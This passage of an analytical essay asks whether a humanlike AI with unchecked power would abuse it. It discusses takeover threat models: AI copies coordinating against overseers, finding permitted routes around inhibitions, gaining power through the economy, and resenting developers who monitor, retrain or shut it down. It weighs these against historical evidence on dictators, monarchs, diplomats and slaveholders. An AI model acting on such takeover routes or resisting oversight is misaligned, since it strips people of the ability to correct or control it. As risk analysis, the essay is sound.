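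Copies of a humanlike AI might not cooperate so readily. Carlsmith notes that copies can each want power for themselves, like clones of a psychopathic egoist. Most people also care more about their own survival than about the survival of someone with an identical character. An AI that inherited this selfishness might see its copies as rivals, and an AI that lost it would be less human. Pessimists therefore have some difficulty arguing that AIs would be as selfish as ordinary humans and also cooperate perfectly with their copies. But rivals can still make deals, as human conspirators do, and copies have an unusual advantage in predicting each other's behavior.

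### Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

People also hold back because other people are about as strong as they are. Amodei doubts that a balance of power between AIs would be as reliable, because companies use similar training methods, which might fail in the same way everywhere. Many AI systems may also be built from a handful of models, and a few badly behaved AIs could do great damage if attack is easier than defence.

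The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that human balances of power take a lot of resources to maintain and often break down. Mowshowitz argues that whatever stability they have depends on facts about people that don't apply to AIs. A person can be in only one place at a time, grows old and dies, and has to work through others who may be unreliable. People also have strong egalitarian instincts, and healthy adults have roughly similar abilities. An AI can run on vastly more hardware than its rivals, and its copies could be good enough at reasoning about one another to coordinate almost perfectly. A humanlike AI might inherit the egalitarian instincts, but the other facts are about people's bodies and circumstances, which an AI can't acquire by learning from text.

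Carlsmith is more hopeful about rivals and overseers. The first superintelligence would probably appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Those AIs could have spent a long time improving computer security and looking for misbehaviour, and competing companies might have systems nearly as strong. AIs that care only about their immediate task, and so have little use for power, could do some of the monitoring. If one company's AI cannot succeed without help from another company's, differences in their training make it less likely that both will go wrong at once.

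Such defences can deter an agent without making takeover impossible. In the table, lowering the chance of success from 99% to 90% is enough to stop the agent with I = 15 and S = 10, because failure would be so bad for it. If it didn't mind failing (F = 0), it would still act at 90%. An AI that cares more about its goals than its own survival, and expects surviving copies to carry on after a failed attempt, might mind failure almost as little. But a failed attempt could lead people to shut down every copy, which would make failure worse for the AI than for a human conspirator whose children and allies survive.

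Even a stable balance between AIs might not protect people. Olson argues that democracy emerges when no leader can defeat the others and the rival groups are too intermingled to divide up the territory. In his example, England in 1689, no victorious faction could impose its will on the rest after decades of conflict, so they agreed on a strong Parliament, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights. The agreement protected the factions that made it, but most of the population had no vote. Olson suggests that other groups gradually won the vote because they were useful to those who had it and hard to suppress. AIs that did not need human labour and could easily overpower people could share power among themselves without offering people any.

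That concern is weaker if some of the AIs side with people, as Carlsmith hopes. But he also warns that relying on powerful AIs to restrain another leaves people exposed if the AIs join forces, or if each one independently stops obeying. He expects that humanity will eventually depend both on AIs not wanting to seize power and on active efforts to prevent them. Societies already try to prevent crime in a similar way, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. They don't expect anyone to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and Carlsmith questions whether anyone is.

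### Inhibitions and the routes they leave open

The formula weighs inhibition against gain, so a large enough gain can always outweigh it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that many inhibitions work more like filters. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing they could do. They also don't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, since they may refuse to lie now even if this will lead them to tell five lies later.

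A filter of this kind may not need to be perfect. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. Honest people also disagree about strange cases, and someone who does may still be perfectly trustworthy where it matters. Carlsmith compares this to recognising photographs of cats, which a system can do well with a slightly odd concept of a cat. If the same system had to create the most catlike thing possible, the result would probably reflect whatever was oddest about its concept. Rejecting forbidden acts is more like recognising cats, while remaking the world to suit the AI's values is more like creating the most catlike thing, so small errors in those values could be disastrous. If that is right, even a rough copy of human inhibitions could be valuable enough for the reassuring argument to work.

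The usual objection is that a capable agent will find a permitted route to the same end. If it will not lie, it will look for a way to take over without lying. If its idea of lying is unclear in some cases, a determined search will find those cases. The agent might also create a second AI to lie on its behalf, much as a ruler unwilling to torture people himself leaves it to a subordinate. AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Carlsmith accepts that it would arise even for an AI that fully met human ideals of virtue, if that AI had enough ways to take over.

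Human norms condemn murder and theft, but they generally allow a person to gain power by persuading voters, outbidding competitors, lending money to people who need it and becoming indispensable to a government. These norms have been adequate for people partly because one person can do only so much buying and persuading in a lifetime. Mowshowitz argues that highly capable AIs could effectively take over just by participating in the economy, because their share of its resources would keep growing. A humanlike AI could take over this way without feeling that it had done anything wrong.

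A takeover through permitted routes would probably be milder than a violent one. An AI that refused to kill on the way to power would still have that inhibition afterwards, so it would be less likely to massacre people. Inherited inhibitions would protect people less from neglect, because humans have much stronger norms against killing than against failing to help strangers. An AI that copied both norms would be unlikely to shoot people, but it might let them lose their land and livelihoods.

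Carlsmith thinks it would be a bad idea to make an AI's inhibitions absolute, so that no gain could outweigh them. People might want an AI to lie when the stakes are high enough, and an AI that must never lie could become obsessed with eliminating the tiniest chance that something it says counts as a lie. The AI would also need a way to choose between absolute rules that conflict. Carlsmith therefore expects inhibitions to have a large but finite weight. An AI with strong enough ambition would then override them, which is the same problem as in the formula. He allows that an absolute rule against killing everybody and taking over the world makes more sense than one against lying, because anyone would want an exception only in far-fetched cases.

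### Whether power would corrupt an AI

So far the agent's motives have stayed the same while its opportunities have changed. The disclosure view of power describes this case, in which *p* in the formula rises and the agent does what it would always have done if it had expected to succeed. Corruption in the stronger sense means that the motives change. Suppose an agent with an inhibition of 25 gains office and doesn't abuse it, even with a 99% chance of success. If holding office gradually lowers that inhibition to 15, the agent will start to abuse its power even though its chances of success haven't changed.

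Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in October 2008 that power would not corrupt a well-designed AI. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he wrote that for power to corrupt such an AI "would be like it starting to bleed red blood", because corruption depends on brain circuits that humans evolved and that would not appear in the AI's code by themselves.

Yudkowsky also argued that people need a rule against cheating to seize power, even when it seems to be for the good of the tribe, because they can sincerely mistake their own interest for everybody's. A mind with unbiased judgement could do without the rule. He wrote that it would not alarm him if a well-designed AI chose to kill one innocent person to save five when it had no other way to save them. A mind immune to corruption may therefore also lack some of the inhibitions that people rely on.

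Some readers doubted that corruption is unique to evolved creatures. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the same behaviour might come from general features of competition, which would also apply to rival AIs. Another argued that self-serving AIs would tend to beat benevolent ones, and that a benevolent AI might have to seize power to keep something worse from getting it. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* argues more simply that once one party is strong enough, it can gain more by exploiting the other than by cooperating. Human brains may have evolved to take advantage of this, but a planning AI could work it out without a special circuit. This kind of exploitation requires no change in the agent's motives, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address it.

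The argument also concerned an AI that people had carefully designed. A language model could still learn corruption from its training text, which includes stories of fallen leaders as well as memoirs, speeches and letters by powerful people. If these people's language becomes more self-important and less concerned with others over time, a model that predicts text well will learn that pattern. Just as a model can write convincingly about hunger without having a stomach, it could then reproduce the effects of a biological adaptation without having the adaptation.

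The model would also learn people's excuses for abusing power. Yudkowsky argues that corrupt people mostly do not think of themselves as corrupt. A model imitating such a person would explain, apparently in good faith, why it needed emergency powers for a little longer. Asking the model about its intentions would reveal little, because the person it imitates would also have given an honest but mistaken answer.

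Imitation might not bring corruption back, for several reasons. People with great power wrote only a small part of the training text, and other people wrote a great deal that condemns them. Post-training also selects a persona, and if that persona is a conscientious assistant, the model has to predict what such a character would do with power, which may be to hand it back. In human stories, decent people usually take years to become corrupt, whereas a model often works on separate tasks and may remember little from one to the next. The training text also contains the rules people made to protect themselves from corruption, so a model that learns the tendency toward corruption probably learns the rules as well.

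Reinforcement learning could produce a similar tendency even without human writing. In Yudkowsky's story, evolution favoured people who took advantage of power when they got it. A training process that rewards an AI for results, without detecting when it got them by exploiting a privileged position, would favour the same behaviour. Carlsmith gives a related reason why good behaviour in safe tests might not last in dangerous situations: better opportunities to seize power give an AI stronger incentives to do so, which he calls "somewhat analogous to 'power corrupts'". An AI could then come to resemble a corrupt ruler even if it hadn't inherited the tendency from people.

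## The historical record of unchecked rulers

Pessimists reply that people with unchecked power have *often* behaved terribly. Testing this claim requires comparing rulers who faced few checks with rulers who faced many, including unremarkable ones.

### State killing and type of government

The American political scientist Rummel tried to count everyone governments murdered between 1900 and 1987 in *20th Century Democide*. His term "democide" covers the intentional killing of unarmed people, including deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not soldiers killed in war. He gathered more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources and worked out low, middle and high figures for 219 regimes and other groups. The middle figures add up to almost 170 million dead, more than four times the number who died in battle over the same period.

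Democracies account for about 1% of that total, and Rummel, adapting Acton, concluded that "power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He divided the remaining governments into authoritarian ones and totalitarian ones, which try to control the economy, religion and culture as well as politics. His lowest total for totalitarian governments is higher than his highest for authoritarian ones, and his lowest for authoritarian governments is higher than his highest for democracies.

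Nearly all the people democracies killed were foreigners, such as German and Japanese civilians in bombed cities and Filipinos during the American conquest. Rummel thought these cases supported his rule, because officials had used censorship and lies to hide the killing. The victims also had no vote in the country that killed them. People living under an AI would probably have no vote either, so how democracies treat their own citizens is a poor guide to how an AI would treat its subjects.

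Rummel's figures are probably too high. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić, 2004) compared his figures for Communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them far too high, mainly because they relied on hearsay and very biased writers. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, which Dulić considered a bad assumption when the estimates were so far apart. The political scientist Barbara Harff complained that Rummel almost always leaned towards the highest guesses, although she defended the attempt to count, since few killers keep accurate records. She lowered her own estimates for Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, which had ranged from 1.9 million to 3 million, after reading a CIA study that put the toll at 1.2 to 1.3 million. Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, partly because he decided that the Chinese famine of 1959–61 was intentional.

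Errors of this size affect the total more than the comparison between democracies and other governments. If Rummel counted the victims of democracies correctly but doubled the true number for every other kind of government, correcting the error would raise the democratic share only from 1% to about 2%.

Most governments with few checks did not kill on anywhere near this scale, which is a bigger difficulty for the pessimists. Fifteen of the 219 regimes and groups account for 151 million of the dead, nearly nine-tenths. Harff points out that Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka authorised military squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters in 1989–90. Harff calls a regime's power "a permissive condition, not a root cause", meaning that it makes mass murder possible but does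 not supply the motive.

Harff reviews later research into that motive. Matthew Krain found that genocides and political mass killings often follow an abrupt change of power, when new leaders crush their opponents. Benjamin Valentino and two colleagues found that mass killing is most likely in civil wars where the government faces a major armed challenge. Both findings fit the pressure of office as an explanation, because these governments were killing to survive. Harff's own data show a higher risk where an ethnic minority rules or where the official ideology excludes part of the population. She adds that the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to remake society to fit an ideology. Many of the victims, including small children, could not have threatened anyone's hold on power.

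### What individual rulers change

Comparing types of government doesn't show how much depends on the ruler, because a collapsing country may produce both a dictator and a great deal of killing, whoever the dictator is. Economists have found ways around this problem, but they mostly measure economic growth, which is easier to measure than cruelty.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office naturally or by accident, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the state of the economy. Its data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 57 of whom died this way. The paper compares growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. The variance of the changes in growth was 31% higher around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders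 do affect growth.

Jones and Olken calculated that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six leaders adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

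Unchecked rulers affect growth more than constrained ones do, but this does not mean that they are worse for it. Growth rose slightly after the deaths of autocrats and fell slightly after the deaths of democrats, and the difference could easily be chance. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, so it is hard to tell which rulers were good for it.

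Jones and Olken also tested a version of Acton's claim. If power gradually corrupts rulers, those who have ruled longest should do the most damage by the end, and growth should recover most after they die. But the length of a leader's rule did not predict the change in growth. This is weak evidence against the view that power changes people, because the sample was only 57 deaths and a ruler can become crueller without slowing the economy.

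Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to test whether economic growth under each autocrat was unusually high or low. By chance alone, 2.5% of autocrats would fall into each group. They found unusually high growth under 3.3% of autocrats, which is within the range of chance, and unusually low growth under 6.8%, which is well outside it. The autocrats in the high-growth group had mostly taken over countries that were already growing fast, since growth was no higher after they took office than before. In the low-growth group, growth fell after the autocrats took office.

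Rizio and Skali's result shows that unchecked power produces more economic disasters than chance would, without extra successes to make up for them. It does not show that the typical autocrat ruins a country, because about 90% of the autocrats fell into neither group. The study also used a broad definition of autocracy that included many half-democratic governments.

Mobutu Sese Seko's rule of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997 was disastrous. He accumulated about $5 billion while his subjects' average income fell by at least half. In 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank for their own use. Mobutu used the courts to imprison whomever he liked, often on charges of corruption.

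Colleagues can constrain a dictator even when voters cannot. UChicago Harris' *Personalist penalty* describes research on 179 countries between 1960 and 2010, which found that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies mainly when one person dominated them. Those in which a party, a legislature or the military constrained the leader grew about as fast as democracies. An AI that governed through copies of itself would be closer to one-man rule than to government by a party committee.

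### Rulers who inherited power

Hereditary monarchs are the closest historical example of people who were given great power without being chosen for their ambition. They should have behaved much better than rulers who fought their way up if most abuse of power happens because ambitious people are the ones who gain it, but about as badly if power mainly reveals what people already want.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer examined 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They started from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who in 1913 used historians' accounts to grade monarchs' intellects and the condition of their states. Woods rated 123 of the rulers capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither. Historians may call a king clever because his country did well, which would bias these ratings.

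Ottinger and Voigtländer addressed this problem with data on inbreeding, which were available for 238 of the rulers. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it harmed their children, so a monarch's ability depended partly on how inbred he or she happened to be. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicted, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability enlarged the state's territory by 16% during the reign and its urban population by 14%.

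Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, was far less inbred. Woods described him as "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere", and Spain flourished under him. His subjects had not earned this improvement and could not make sure it lasted.

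Where parliaments or other bodies placed substantial limits on the monarch, the monarch's ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population. In England, the link between a ruler's ability and the state's performance disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger. Such limits reduce both the harm an incompetent monarch can do and the good a capable one can do. People overseeing an AI would face a similar tradeoff, because controls strong enough to stop a bad system would also hold back a good one.

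These findings don't measure how kind the rulers were. Woods tried to keep moral traits out of his ratings of intellect, and he counted gains in territory as success. Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars than others, but they won more of their battles and took richer, more urban land. They seem to have been good at choosing wars they could win, and those wars harmed the people they conquered.

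The record still gives some support to selection. Woods judged the condition of the state to be good in 143 reigns, bad in 104 and neither in 92, so rulers who inherited power did not usually ruin their countries. Ottinger and Voigtländer also cite a study by Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol, which found that since 1875 countries with weak constraints on their leaders have grown faster under hereditary rulers than under others. Besley and Reynal-Querol attribute this to heirs taking a longer view, but another possible reason is that heirs did not have to be ruthless to gain power. Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, who are among the men Rummel considers most responsible for mass murder, all rose through violent political movements.

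But many heirs also did terrible things. Ivan the Terrible inherited Moscow at three, and in 1570 his men killed thousands of people in his own city of Novgorod because he suspected it of treason. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his nineteen brothers strangled. Each was a possible claimant to the throne, so the killings are a clear example of the pressure of office. Medieval kings may also have killed fewer people than modern dictators simply because they had no railways, police files or mass parties. Rizio and Skali count the Kims of North Korea, who inherited a modern state, among the rulers who plundered their countries.

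Leopold II of Belgium is a better example of power revealing motives that a ruler already had. He became Belgium's constitutional king in 1865, and ministers and a parliament controlled most of what he could do there. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament limited his power. His agents took hostages and killed or mutilated villagers to make others collect rubber. Historians generally think that millions of people died from violence, hunger and disease, though there was no reliable census. Because he ruled both countries during the same years, his character cannot explain the difference in how he ruled them.

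Leopold shared the racial contempt that was common in Europe at the time, which might explain some of the difference in how he treated Belgians and the Congolese. He was also ambitious and had schemed for years to get a colony, but he was king because he inherited the throne, not because anyone chose him for his ambition. If a ruler who wasn't selected for ambition could act as Leopold did, a developer who avoids selecting for ambition cannot assume that the AI will be harmless.

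Rulers who inherited power were not ordinary people, either. They grew up expecting obedience, among courtiers who had reason to flatter them, and this may have made them worse than an ordinary person would have been in the same position. They are therefore weaker evidence that power reveals motives people already had. Selection for people willing to fight for power probably explains much of the difference between the average ruler and the worst, but it doesn't explain why some people who never had to fight for power abused it anyway.

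### Mao and the famine of 1959–61

Unchecked power can be disastrous even when the ruler is not trying to get rich. Rizio and Skali's example is Mao Zedong, who launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial country within a few years. The government moved peasants into huge communes, took many of them away from the fields to make steel in small furnaces, and ordered untested farming methods. Local officials had learned that expressing doubt was dangerous, so they competed to report record harvests. The state then took its share of the grain based on these inflated reports, which left villages without enough to eat.

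In the summer of 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the exaggerated reports and waste of the Great Leap Forward. He did not propose replacing Mao. Mao circulated the letter at a party meeting, denounced Peng, dismissed him and started a campaign against officials with similar views. After that, fewer people were willing to report hunger. The Leap continued for more than another year, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine. Most estimates of the death toll fall between 15 million and 45 million.

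Several explanations apply here. Mao had won a civil war, so he had been selected for ruthlessness, and he was protecting his authority when he turned on Peng. But his aim was abundance, and he would presumably have preferred a good harvest to a famine. The policy was so deadly because people who knew it was failing were afraid to say so, and because nobody could overrule Mao when one of them did.

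An AI might avoid part of this, because it could measure harvests itself instead of relying on frightened officials, and it would probably understand farming better than Mao did. But these advantages would help only if it was willing to change its mind. Mao received an accurate warning and still did not change course. An AI equally sure of its plan could dismiss complaints as ignorance or sabotage. If its advisers were its own copies, they would probably share its mistake, and perhaps none of them would write a warning like Peng's letter.

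Mao's policies changed much more after his death than during his life. In *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, Jones (2008) reports that China's economy grew 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, but warns that a single case could be a coincidence. He also describes a study comparing successful and failed assassination attempts on autocrats. When the autocrat died, countries moved to democracy at three times the usual rate. A ruler's death has often been the first chance to undo their actions, and people living under an AI might never get that chance.

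### A king who gave up power

King Juan Carlos of Spain also gave up power. The dictator Francisco Franco had chosen him, a grandson of the last king, as his successor, and when Franco died in 1975 Juan Carlos took over most of his powers. He appointed a reforming prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, who legalised opposition parties and held free elections in 1977. The constitution of 1978 left the king with a largely ceremonial role. When soldiers stormed parliament in February 1981, he went on television in uniform and told the country that the crown would not tolerate the coup.

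Spain went from −7 under Franco to +10 by 1982 on the scale that Rizio and Skali use, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). Juan Carlos received a dictator's powers without fighting for them and gave nearly all of them away within three years. We would expect this from at least some heirs if the selection explanation is right, and it is hard to reconcile with Glaucon's claim that nobody who could safely be unjust would stay just.

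It is unclear whether Juan Carlos could safely have kept Franco's powers. His grandfather had lost the throne in 1931, many Spaniards wanted a republic, and strikes and protests were spreading. He might have lost the crown if he had held on to those powers, whereas he had a good chance of keeping it as a constitutional king. He may have given them up out of conviction, prudence or both. An AI that nobody could remove would have no prudential reason to give up power, so it would need the conviction.

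### Whether a secure ruler would be gentler

The best historical argument that a secure AI would be gentle is that rulers are dangerous when they fear losing power. Research by Krain and by Valentino's group found that new leaders kill their opponents and that governments at war with rebels kill civilians. Mehmed III would have had little reason to kill his brothers if none of them could have taken the throne. An AI that no human or rival machine could overthrow would not need to kill to stay in power.

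Some evidence suggests that secure dictators also govern better. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators from 116 countries, found that economic growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens, whether from age or political risk. This agrees with Olson's argument about long reigns. But the study measures growth, not killing, and Olson's argument does not apply to an AI that needs no human labour.

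Security may also be hard to achieve, or to believe in. Stalin had defeated his main rivals within the Communist Party by about 1930, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police executed nearly 700,000 people, most of whom had never been able to challenge him. A humanlike AI that inherited such suspicion could keep seeing plots long after people had lost the ability to carry them out. It might also decide that it would be secure only if people could never build another AI. The steps it took to prevent that, such as constant surveillance or the destruction of industry, could be terrible for people even if the AI relaxed afterwards.

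Fear also restrains rulers. A king who taxes his peasants too heavily risks a revolt, and one who murders nobles at random gives the rest a reason to unite against him. A ruler who could not be overthrown would lose one motive for killing rivals, but also one reason to treat everyone else tolerably. Rummel thought that when the balance of power shifts far enough towards a ruling elite, murder can become routine policy for as long as the elite lasts.

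Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic is an example of what people can do when they feel that nothing will stop them. In 1977 he crowned himself emperor in a ceremony that cost about $30 million. When schoolchildren protested against having to wear uniforms made by a company his wife owned, he had them arrested and killed, though they were no threat to his throne. Bokassa was less secure than he felt, and the killings helped to bring him down. French troops overthrew him a few months later, in September 1979.

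Like every other ruler on record, he had rivals at home or abroad, slept, ate food that other people cooked, and relied on guards who could turn on him. Since none of these rulers was completely secure, it is often impossible to tell whether a cruel act served survival or would have happened anyway. The surviving accounts are also lopsided. Chroniclers wrote more about massacres than about quiet decades, while many victims, particularly in colonies, died unrecorded.

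A ruler whose power is secure should have less reason to kill rivals and rebels, and such killings account for much of the bloodshed in the record. But the worst death tolls came from plans to transform society, which would have been easier to carry out if nobody had been able to resist. A secure AI that was content to leave people as they are might be milder than most kings. But if it had inherited the kind of conviction that drove Mao, its security would make things worse, because no army, successor or foreign power could stop it.

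## How ordinary people behave when enforcement is absent

Kings and dictators are unusual people, even those who inherited their power. People who gained impunity through a job or a piece of property provide better evidence about ordinary human motives.

### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until late 2002, New York police ticketed United Nations diplomats for illegal parking, but diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. In about five years the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries, who all had the same immunity and mostly worked within a mile of the same building.

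The average Kuwaiti diplomat left 249 parking tickets unpaid each year, the average Egyptian 141 and the average Nigerian 59. Diplomats from 22 countries, including Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan, left practically none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, based on surveys of experts and investors. For missions of equal size, a country as clean as Norway had about 80% fewer violations than one as corrupt as Nigeria. The link held when they allowed for national income, and when they counted only tickets issued late at night and more than five blocks from the UN, which diplomats are very unlikely to have got while working. But there were many exceptions. Kuwait was rated less corrupt than average, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor scores but no unpaid tickets. The simple correlation across countries was only 0.18.

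Glaucon predicted that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had the ring of Gyges. The diplomats could all break some rules without being punished, but they behaved very differently from one another.

Some diplomats may have feared punishment at home, though Fisman and Miguel found little sign of it. Their search of 504 European news outlets turned up 25 stories on diplomats' parking violations, mostly about the problem in general, and diplomats who collected tickets early in their stay did not leave New York any sooner. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence is not conclusive, and that a diplomat's record may reflect what people at home tolerate more than the diplomat's own values.

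In October 2002, New York City gained the power to remove diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and diplomats' parking violations fell by about 98%. The rate per Egyptian diplomat fell from 141 a year to one every three years, so they evidently could have parked legally before. Fisman and Miguel concluded that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in national norms.

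Good norms also weakened a little over time. Diplomats broke parking rules more often the longer they had lived in New York, and the increase was proportionally steepest for those from the least corrupt countries. The published regression implies that doubling the time spent in the city raised violations by about 11% for a diplomat from a country like Norway and 4% for one from a country like Nigeria. Diplomats from the least corrupt countries started with so few tickets that they still behaved far better. The difference between the two groups' increases was no longer statistically reliable when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record.

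Some people keep rules even when nobody can punish them, and they tend to come from places where most officials keep those rules too. This is mildly encouraging for the argument that human motives would make an AI safe, because it shows that people do internalise norms. But "human norms" is too vague a description of what an AI might inherit. The training text comes both from people who would park in front of a fire hydrant every day if they could not be punished and from people who never would, and developers have to make the AI behave like the second group. An AI's norms could also erode if it spends its time among other AIs and picks up their habits, as the diplomats seem to have picked up their colleagues'.

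The parking study covers only a minor offense. Most people are much more inhibited about killing than about blocking a driveway, but seizing a country also brings a much larger gain than a parking space does. The study doesn't show whether the inhibition or the gain grows faster as offenses become more serious.

Feelings towards the host country may also have mattered. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many violations as others. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, also reported more violations by officials from countries where people disliked the United States, but that result did not hold up under the statistical method Fisman and Miguel later preferred.

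### Small societies that restrain would-be bosses

A hunting band of thirty people has no police, so its members do all the enforcing. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of such bands, and of small farming and herding tribes, to find out how they stop anyone from taking charge.

Hunter-gatherers usually respond first with mockery when someone acts superior or tries to give orders. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief", and when a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they showed him that they found it funny. If ridicule fails, people ignore the man's orders, choose another leader, refuse to speak to him or move away without him. Jean Briggs, an anthropologist adopted by an Inuit family in northern Canada, showed her temper too often, and the band shunned her for three months.

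Bands kill a domineering man only as a last resort. Boehm found reports of such executions among Inuit, Australian Aborigines, Native North Americans and African foragers. The group often asks one of the man's own relatives to kill him, so that nobody has a duty to avenge him. Even a very strong man is easy to kill, because hunters own lethal weapons and can attack him while he sleeps.

In a 1993 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm argued that people in these societies keep them equal on purpose. He rejected the older view that their equality results from circumstances, such as the difficulty of accumulating wealth while on the move. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members form a coalition that dominates anyone who tries to dominate them.

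People on several continents will risk their lives to bring down a bully. This could mean that humans deeply dislike domination, in which case an AI that learned from people might dislike it too. It could also mean that human decency depends on other people being able to punish. Boehm's theory contains elements of both. He thinks humans love their personal freedom but also have an innate tendency to dominate, and that foragers watch their leaders closely because they expect a person with a little authority to want more.

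Behaviour inside the household favours the second reading. The coalition protects the heads of households from one another but rarely interferes in how they behave at home. Boehm describes Yanomamo men in the Amazon who will not take an order from their own chief but beat their wives severely. A chief did once step in when a man seemed about to beat his wife to death. These men object to being dominated themselves, but not to domination in general.

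People also tolerate bosses when they can't easily get rid of them. Boehm cites a colony of Inuit outcasts in which one man took the wives of two others and taunted the first husband, until one of the victims and another man killed him. In Greenland, a powerful shaman who had killed repeatedly was still intimidating his band when the observers left. Some foragers, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, settled in permanent villages, stored food, and came to accept chiefs and social classes as proper.

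Boehm looked for any account that contained useful detail and found a few dozen, which are not a representative sample. He admits that many of the executions probably come from stories that bands told about their past. His survey establishes that such restraint is widespread, but not how often it fails.

Other anthropologists' main criticism is that these societies are less equal, and their members less fond of equality, than the label "egalitarian" suggests. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) document inequality in seven areas of supposedly egalitarian life, including leadership, gender and reproduction. They think relative equality persists because most people can secure their own food, status and autonomy, and do so. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) raises the separate objection that scholars projected generalisations about modern foragers onto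 our earliest ancestors.

An experiment with the Hadza supports the emphasis on self-interest. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, let people anonymously give a campmate tokens worth food or take the campmate's tokens. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, 41% of those who started with more gave some away and 30% took even more. In daily life the Hadza share a great deal, partly because those who have less demand it. In experiments described in Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved*, the amount of honey people put into a common pot depended on the norms of their current camp rather than on any fixed personal generosity.

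This criticism doesn't refute Boehm's list of punishments, but it weakens the hopeful reading of it. If foragers share because others can demand it, they are poor evidence about an AI that nobody can make demands of. An AI also couldn't be killed in its sleep, as a forager could. The motive that the survey supports most clearly, a hatred of taking orders, could make a humanlike AI more dangerous while people still control it, because it would have a reason to resent the developers who monitor it, retrain it and can switch it off.

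### Slaveholders

Slavery gave ordinary people a power over others that foragers deny to their best hunters. In 1860 about one free family in four in the American slave states owned slaves, and about half of the owners held fewer than five people. The owners included farmers, widows, doctors and clergymen. Nearly all of them had gained this power only by buying people or, in many cases, inheriting them.

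The law did little to restrain slaveholders. In 1669 Virginia's assembly declared that a master who killed a resisting slave while punishing him had committed no felony, since nobody would deliberately destroy his own property. In 1829 the North Carolina judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia and shot her as she ran from a whipping. Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute" or slaves would not fully submit. He said he felt the harshness of this rule, but as a judge he upheld it because he thought slavery could not survive without it. He expected owners' self-interest, their affection for people they had grown up with and the disgust of their neighbours to prevent most cruelty, and the jury that convicted Mann had evidently felt some of that disgust.

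By the 1850s the Southern states treated the murder of a slave as a crime. But courts would not hear enslaved people's testimony against whites, so an owner who killed without white witnesses had little to fear.

Slaveholders' self-interest protected enslaved people's lives to some extent. About 400,000 captives from Africa landed in what became the United States, and their descendants numbered nearly four million by 1860. Jamaica received roughly a million captives and sent some of them on to other colonies, yet it had only about 310,000 enslaved people when slavery ended there in 1834. Disease and the brutal work of growing sugar account for much of the difference. But some Caribbean planters also openly calculated that it was cheaper to work people to death and buy replacements than to raise children. After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, replacements were harder to get and planters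 tried harder to keep mothers and infants alive, but Jamaica's enslaved population kept falling.

Under convict leasing, Southern states after the Civil War rented prisoners, most of them black, to mines, railways and plantations. The employers had much the same power over them as slaveholders had over slaves, but had not bought them and lost nothing when they died. In some years more than a third of Alabama's leased convicts died. "One dies, get another," a Southerner told a conference in 1883. These employers differed from slaveholders as Olson's roving bandits, who take what they can and move on, differ from his stationary bandits, who gain from keeping their victims productive.

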